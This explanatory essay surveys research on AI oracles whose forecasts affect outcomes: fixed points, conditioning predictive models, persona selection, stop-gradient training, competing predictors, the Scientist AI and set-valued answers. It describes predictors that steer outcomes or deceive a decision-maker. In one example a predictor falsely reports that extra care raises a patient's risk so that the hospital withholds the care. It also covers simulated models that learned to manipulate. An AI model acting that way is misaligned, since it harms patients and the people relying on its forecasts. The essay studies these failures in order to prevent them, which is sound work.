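Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably train for consequence-blindness. A definition of consequence-blindness would have to cover the ways a prediction can affect its own outcome, whether through its readers, AI systems that anticipate it, or correlations with copies of the model, as well as its effect on which questions people ask next. A predictor that followed causal decision theory would ignore the correlations, and one that followed a "lonely" version would also ignore its effect on other agents. Nobody knows how to control which decision theory a model learns. Hudson and Treutlein agree that the ideal version is unlikely to arise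 by default.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend conditioning the model on worlds that contain no powerful AI. This has serious drawbacks, although a mathematical proof from such a world would be as good as any other, and they mainly want the model for research. Hudson and Treutlein point out that such a world would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It would also be a poor guide to share prices in a market where traders use AI. Developers also cannot train the model on real cases, as Armstrong's erasures allow, because no random draw can produce a world in which oracles are impossible.

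### Fixed points without a model of oneself

A predictor that has no representation of itself can still make self-fulfilling predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) explains how this could happen if its model of the world merely includes some accurate predictor. Suppose it forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising whatever seems implausible. In one draft, people consult a trusted machine that predicts X, and their reaction produces Y instead. That is implausible because the machine is always right, so the next draft has the machine predict Y. People then react to Y, and the revisions continue until the machine's prediction matches the outcome.

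With the bank-run function, if the first draft has the trusted machine announce 50%, the next has it announce 47.6%, and further revisions lower the figure until it settles at 10%. A first draft of 65% climbs to 90%. Any first draft below 60% ends at 10%, and any above 60% ends at 90%. An arbitrary first guess therefore determines whether the procedure, which isn't biased toward predictable outcomes, forecasts a sound bank or a collapsing one.

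When questioned, the post's author conceded that this would not always happen, because repairing one implausible detail can create another. A fixed point would still be among the most plausible stories, so a good search would tend to find it. If a program started with a million drafts and discarded those in which the trusted machine turned out wrong, only drafts in which the machine was right would remain. Repeated use could have the same effect if people keep asking a question and the predictor learns each time how they responded to its last answer.

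### Whether current models are still predictors

Every remedy based on conditioning assumes that the system is a predictor. That assumption may not hold for leading models, which now go through heavy reinforcement learning after pre-training and which people use as agents. Hubinger and colleagues recognized this problem in 2023. They used the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback still predicts text, under a condition that the training has selected. If the hypothesis is false and training produces an agent with a goal, there is no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop the agent from pursuing that goal.

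A theorem by Tomek Korbak and co-authors supports the hypothesis in an ideal case. If training penalises departures from the pre-trained model with strength β, the best fine-tuned model gives each output x the probability

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the pre-trained model and r is the reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward as the logarithm of the likelihood. When β is 1, two extra points of reward multiply an output's relative probability by about 7.4. As β approaches zero, only the reward matters. Real training need not reach this ideal, and fine-tuned models often lose variety in a way that the theorem would not predict.

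The evidence since then mostly supports the view that pre-training produces predictors, but is less clear about later training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reports that purely predictive training has kept producing predictors through substantial scaling. Hubinger lowered the chance that pre-training alone causes a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger argues that modest reinforcement learning mostly draws out a character the pre-trained model could already portray, and that models were still largely at that stage in November 2025, but that enough training on long tasks, such as running a business, would probably create real agents. A commenter on the post objected that the distinction between predictors and agents offers little comfort, since users will ask a predictor what a capable agent would do and then act on the answer.

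*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects evidence that assistants are still portraying a character. A model trained to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people, but it does not if the prompts in the same training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. This makes sense if the model treats each example as evidence about what sort of character would write it. Many of the internal features that researchers find in pre-trained models also survive later training.

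Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that post-training gradually removes the model's ability to generate other kinds of text. If so, a prompt describing a world without AI might have little effect.

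Even if the persona account is right, today's assistants don't fit the 2023 recommendation. Hubinger and colleagues wanted models to predict humans in worlds without powerful AI, but developers train assistants to answer as an AI. When someone asks an assistant about a bank run, the model predicts what that AI character would say, so whether the forecast exploits its influence depends partly on the character.

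In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 often judged news articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. They suspected that it treated the future as fiction. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training models to forecast, using questions whose outcomes are already known. Like pre-training, this neither rewards steering nor corrects it. Training on the outcomes of forecasts that people had read could reward steering, because a model could score better by influencing events to match its forecasts.

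Forecasters can also influence one another through prediction markets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model with access to a market can copy the market's probabilities. If traders in that market consult models, a model's forecast can shift those probabilities and so influence later forecasts, even if no model represents its own role in this loop.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models exploit their influence on the outcomes they forecast. Researchers could tell a model how readers will respond to its forecasts, vary which of two self-consistent outcomes is more predictable, and see whether its forecasts shift toward that outcome.

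### People who adapt to a prediction

Some evidence suggests that people choose differently when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave people a choice based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to act when someone has already predicted your choice. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In a one-round version with 601 participants, 15.3% took only Box B when they believed a random device had filled it, compared with 42–45% when they believed an AI had predicted their choice.

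In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The predictions were not real forecasts. For 101 participants the AI always predicted both boxes, and for the other 100 it always predicted only Box B. In the first group more people took both boxes as the rounds went on, so the AI's accuracy rose. By the last round only 30.6% took Box B alone. In the second group behaviour and accuracy stayed roughly level. Although the AI never changed its predictions, its accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

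Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could explain much of it. In the first group, anyone who took only Box B received nothing and had an obvious reason to switch. In the second, the same choice paid $3 every time, and people had less reason to notice that taking both boxes would have paid $4. Participants also saw each prediction only after choosing, whereas people who consult an oracle see its forecast before they act.

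## Accepting the influence and removing the oracle's choice

Most of the proposals so far have the oracle predict a world that its answer does not affect. But people consult an oracle because they intend to act on its answers. Heitzig therefore suggests accepting this influence and removing the oracle's choice among several answers that would each come true if the oracle gave them. Work on training methods, competing predictors and the Scientist AI pursues the same aim in other ways.

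### Holding the outcome fixed during training

A developer can reward an oracle for matching outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. The simplest method is repeated retraining. The oracle announces a forecast, people react, and the developer retrains the oracle on what happened, as if the forecast had not influenced it. With enough data, each round replaces the forecast p with f(p).

In the bank-run example, the forecast moves as it did when a predictor revised its drafts of the future, so the starting point again determines the result. A forecast that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.355 and goes on to approach 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.718 and goes on to approach 0.9. Close to the dividing line at 0.6, each round increases the forecast's distance from the line by about 22%. Close to 0.1, each round reduces the remaining distance to 0.1 by about 60%, and close to 0.9,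 the distance to 0.9 shrinks by about 36%.

Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps, can work the same way. At each step the training software calculates how the score would change if the forecast moved slightly. For the quadratic score, that rate of change is

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term pulls the forecast towards the true probability. The second rewards the oracle for making the outcome more predictable. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant in this calculation, and applying it to the outcome deletes the second term. At the accurate forecast of 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.02. Training on both terms would therefore push the forecast on towards certainty, while training with the stop-gradient would leave it at 0.9. Recorded outcomes enter the calculation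 as constants anyway, so the instruction matters mainly when a developer trains the oracle against a model of how people react.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Which fixed point results depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, so the oracle doesn't select it to serve a goal. Similarly, a prediction market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

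Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, so the developer retrains the model towards 20%. At a forecast of 20%, the patients get no extra care and their risk is 90%, so the next round of training pushes the forecast back up, and training never converges.

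The main objection, as with models trained on past data, is that a model can learn to steer outcomes even if the gradient never reinforces steering. As Hudson points out, a model may learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Companies may also keep whichever models forecast best, including any that did well by influencing the outcome.

### Setting predictors against each other

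The hospital could avoid this loop by asking for two forecasts of the patient's risk, one with extra care and one without. A forecast affects the patient only through the care the hospital chooses, so a forecast that already specifies the care cannot change its own accuracy.

The predictor can still change the hospital's choice. Under the quadratic score, the 90% risk without extra care is more predictable than the 20% risk with it, so it earns a higher expected score (0.82 against 0.68). The predictor therefore does best by telling the truth about patients without extra care and falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody tests the false claim. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no symmetric scoring rule guarantees that a decision-maker who takes the best-looking action gets the best one.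 A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which are good.

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the results add up to zero. For each action, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast it receives.

Suppose both predictors falsely report that the risk with extra care is 95%. The hospital withholds the care, and each predictor has a net score of zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital believes it and provides the care. The truthful predictor then scores 0.68 and the other −0.445, so the truthful one is ahead by 1.125. Each therefore has a reason to report the true figure. Neither gains from making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both scores equally.

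Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of honesty by chance.

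Reports about the other actions may still be wrong, although a rival could exploit a very large error. To get accurate reports on these actions, a principal can sometimes pick one at random, excluding any that would be too harmful to try.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has better information than the others about a certain action, its expected score is positive whenever the principal takes that action, so it again has an incentive to steer the principal toward it. The theorem also assumes that each predictor treats the others' reports as fixed. Two copies of a model that always answered alike would both score zero whatever they reported, so neither would have an incentive to be honest.

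Hudson tested the scheme in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated principal favoured the actions predicted to benefit it most. Hudson let the gradient pass through the principal's choice so that training would reward manipulation. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy across all the actions rose and the principal's results kept improving.

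A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training it against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as a stop-gradient on the principal's choice, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Training it against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the stop-gradient did. Hudson suspects that the more accurate version benefits when the principal takes the action whose outcome that version predicts better. If so, unequal knowledge helped the principal here, even though it weakens the theorem.

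The principal also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what they order. Adding detail multiplies the options, but the principal can repeatedly split the remaining options in half and compare the two halves, so a million actions need only about 20 comparisons.

The larger limitation is that the scheme needs a principal who chooses. In a bank run, thousands of depositors decide for themselves. A forecast based on an assumption about what they would all do would not help any of them decide whether to withdraw.

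### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI separates predicting from choosing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a training objective that depends only on fixed data and gives each question one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues developed this into a formal design in 2026.

The Predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data. Its training does not take into account the effects of its published answers. Developers are not allowed to choose between two versions of Q by comparing how their published forecasts turned out, but they may add those outcomes to the data for a later version.

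Q models a published answer as an intervention, written do(answer = q), in which the system publishes q regardless of what it would otherwise have announced. If Q instead treated an announcement of 90% as evidence, its estimate could also reflect the possibility that a good forecaster had seen signs of trouble at the bank. Q(y given x, do(answer = q)) is therefore Q's estimate of the reaction function at q. This estimate has a single correct value for each q, even if the reaction function has several fixed points.

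Separate code, called the Scaffold, looks for an answer that satisfies

q = Q(y given x, do(answer = q)).

In the bank-run example, the Scaffold would find that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation. It chooses among them by criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. One possible criterion is the lowest predicted probability of harm, which selects 0.1. If no answer satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. With the deposit guarantee that takes effect at a forecast of 50%, it would announce 50%, although the true probability would then be 20%. A further check, the guardrail, withholds any answer that would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be if the system published nothing.

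Bengio and colleagues prove that an ideal Q does not favour any future over another that its initial assumptions treat alike. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this property cannot drive the point from both sides towards a target on the right, because symmetry would require it to drive the point equally towards the target's mirror image on the left. It could still drive the point towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

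Real training only approaches the ideal, so their main theorem is about imperfect predictors. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous one is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

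The proof assumes that training cannot multiply the share without limit. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. For example, 10,000 independent errors with a 1% chance each would all occur with probability 10^−20,000, though real errors need not be independent.

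This argument offers little protection against a bank run, because a single forecast of 90% can ruin a bank even if the forecast is accurate. Protection there has to come from the Scaffold and the guardrail, so it depends on the criteria and on Q's estimates of harm.

The 2026 paper specifies a design but does not provide a working system. For example, the design requires software that separates verified facts from claims that somebody made, but the paper gives no finished algorithm for this. It also leaves experiments to future work.

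### Answering with a set

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The reaction function now takes sets, so f(C) is the true probability after the oracle announces the set C. The empty set, ∅, stands for declining to answer, and f(∅) is the baseline.

A reader may narrow the answer, for instance by believing only its upper half, and act on that. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

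C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

However the reader narrows such an answer, the resulting probability is still in the set. Every probability in the set would also result from some way of narrowing the answer.

Requiring only that f(C) be in C would not be enough. In the bank-run example, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have no members in common, so there is no smallest answer and the oracle would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but a reader would learn nothing from that answer.

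The stronger condition always has a smallest solution, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C never shrinks F(C). Call a set C safe if it contains F(C). The set of all probabilities is safe, so safe sets exist.

Let L be the part that all safe sets share. For every safe C, F(L) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. So F(L) lies inside L, which makes L safe. Applying F again shows that F(L) is also safe, so L lies inside F(L), and the two sets are equal. Every solution is safe and therefore contains L, so L is the smallest solution.

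This proof doesn't require f to be continuous. With the deposit guarantee, no single forecast is accurate, but a set of forecasts can be. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.8 if the oracle gives no answer, and depositors respond to the midpoint of a set. The answer must then contain 0.8. Announcing 0.8 makes the probability 0.2, so the answer must also contain 0.2. Announcing 0.2 makes the probability 0.8, and announcing both makes it 0.2, so the smallest answer is {0.2, 0.8}.

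In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. The baseline chance of success is 0.4, and single forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be self-fulfilling. If the forecast is a set of probabilities, people respond to its midpoint, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4.

To find the smallest answer, the oracle starts with the baseline and repeatedly adds the reaction to every subset of the values found so far. Announcing 0.40 produces 0.31. Announcing 0.31 produces 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together produces 0.27. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. The set excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is below 0.8, which separates the pessimistic and optimistic outcomes.

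Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" answer, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. For the startup, this set is [0.10, 0.90], which includes the optimistic outcomes but is too wide to guide many decisions.

Restricting the oracle to intervals removes the gaps. The result is especially simple when higher single forecasts never lower the true probability, and any probability that results from announcing a range could also result from announcing a single forecast within it. If f is also continuous for single forecasts, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. A bank with a baseline of 40% would then get an answer of 10% to 40%, and one with a baseline of 70% would get 70% to 90%. The smallest answer in the startup example contains isolated points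 because that example breaks the condition on ranges.

The main practical difficulty is estimating f, because people react only to the answer the oracle gives. Even if answers are limited to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals and 2^101 possible sets. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to unannounced answers. The definition also assumes that all readers narrow a set to the same answer, but an optimistic investor and a pessimistic founder might narrow it differently.

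### Who makes the choice now

If an oracle is repeatedly retrained, whoever sets the first forecast can decide the outcome. Using the historical frequency of bank runs as the first forecast is an arbitrary way to settle whether a bank survives, though it may sound neutral.

In the Scientist AI design, the people who write the criteria choose between the fixed points. Accuracy cannot determine which one to choose, so somebody has to judge which outcome is better. The design at least makes that judgement open to inspection.

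Heitzig's rule looks more neutral because it doesn't depend on which outcomes are good, and Heitzig suggests it as a tie-break for the Scaffold. However, the rule produces a set, while the Scaffold publishes one number. The form of the set also matters, since the formula in the startup example gives a chance of success of about 22% after the smallest answer and 41% after the even-handed one. Heitzig accepts that choosing between them is a real modelling decision. People can make that decision once, before they know which questions will come up, so the oracle cannot adjust it case by case.

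Joint scoring rules give the choice to the principal, which is where it belongs in a hospital.

An oracle could still influence the choice through its estimates of how people would react to answers it does not give. Suppose Q overestimates the chance of a run after every forecast below 60%, so none of them appears to satisfy the equation. The Scaffold then publishes 60%, which proves accurate. Nobody discovers the mistake, because nobody announced 10%. Heitzig's search relies on similar estimates, and Hudson's scheme gives predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the principal does not take. Repeated retraining avoids this problem because it uses only the outcomes of forecasts that people heard.
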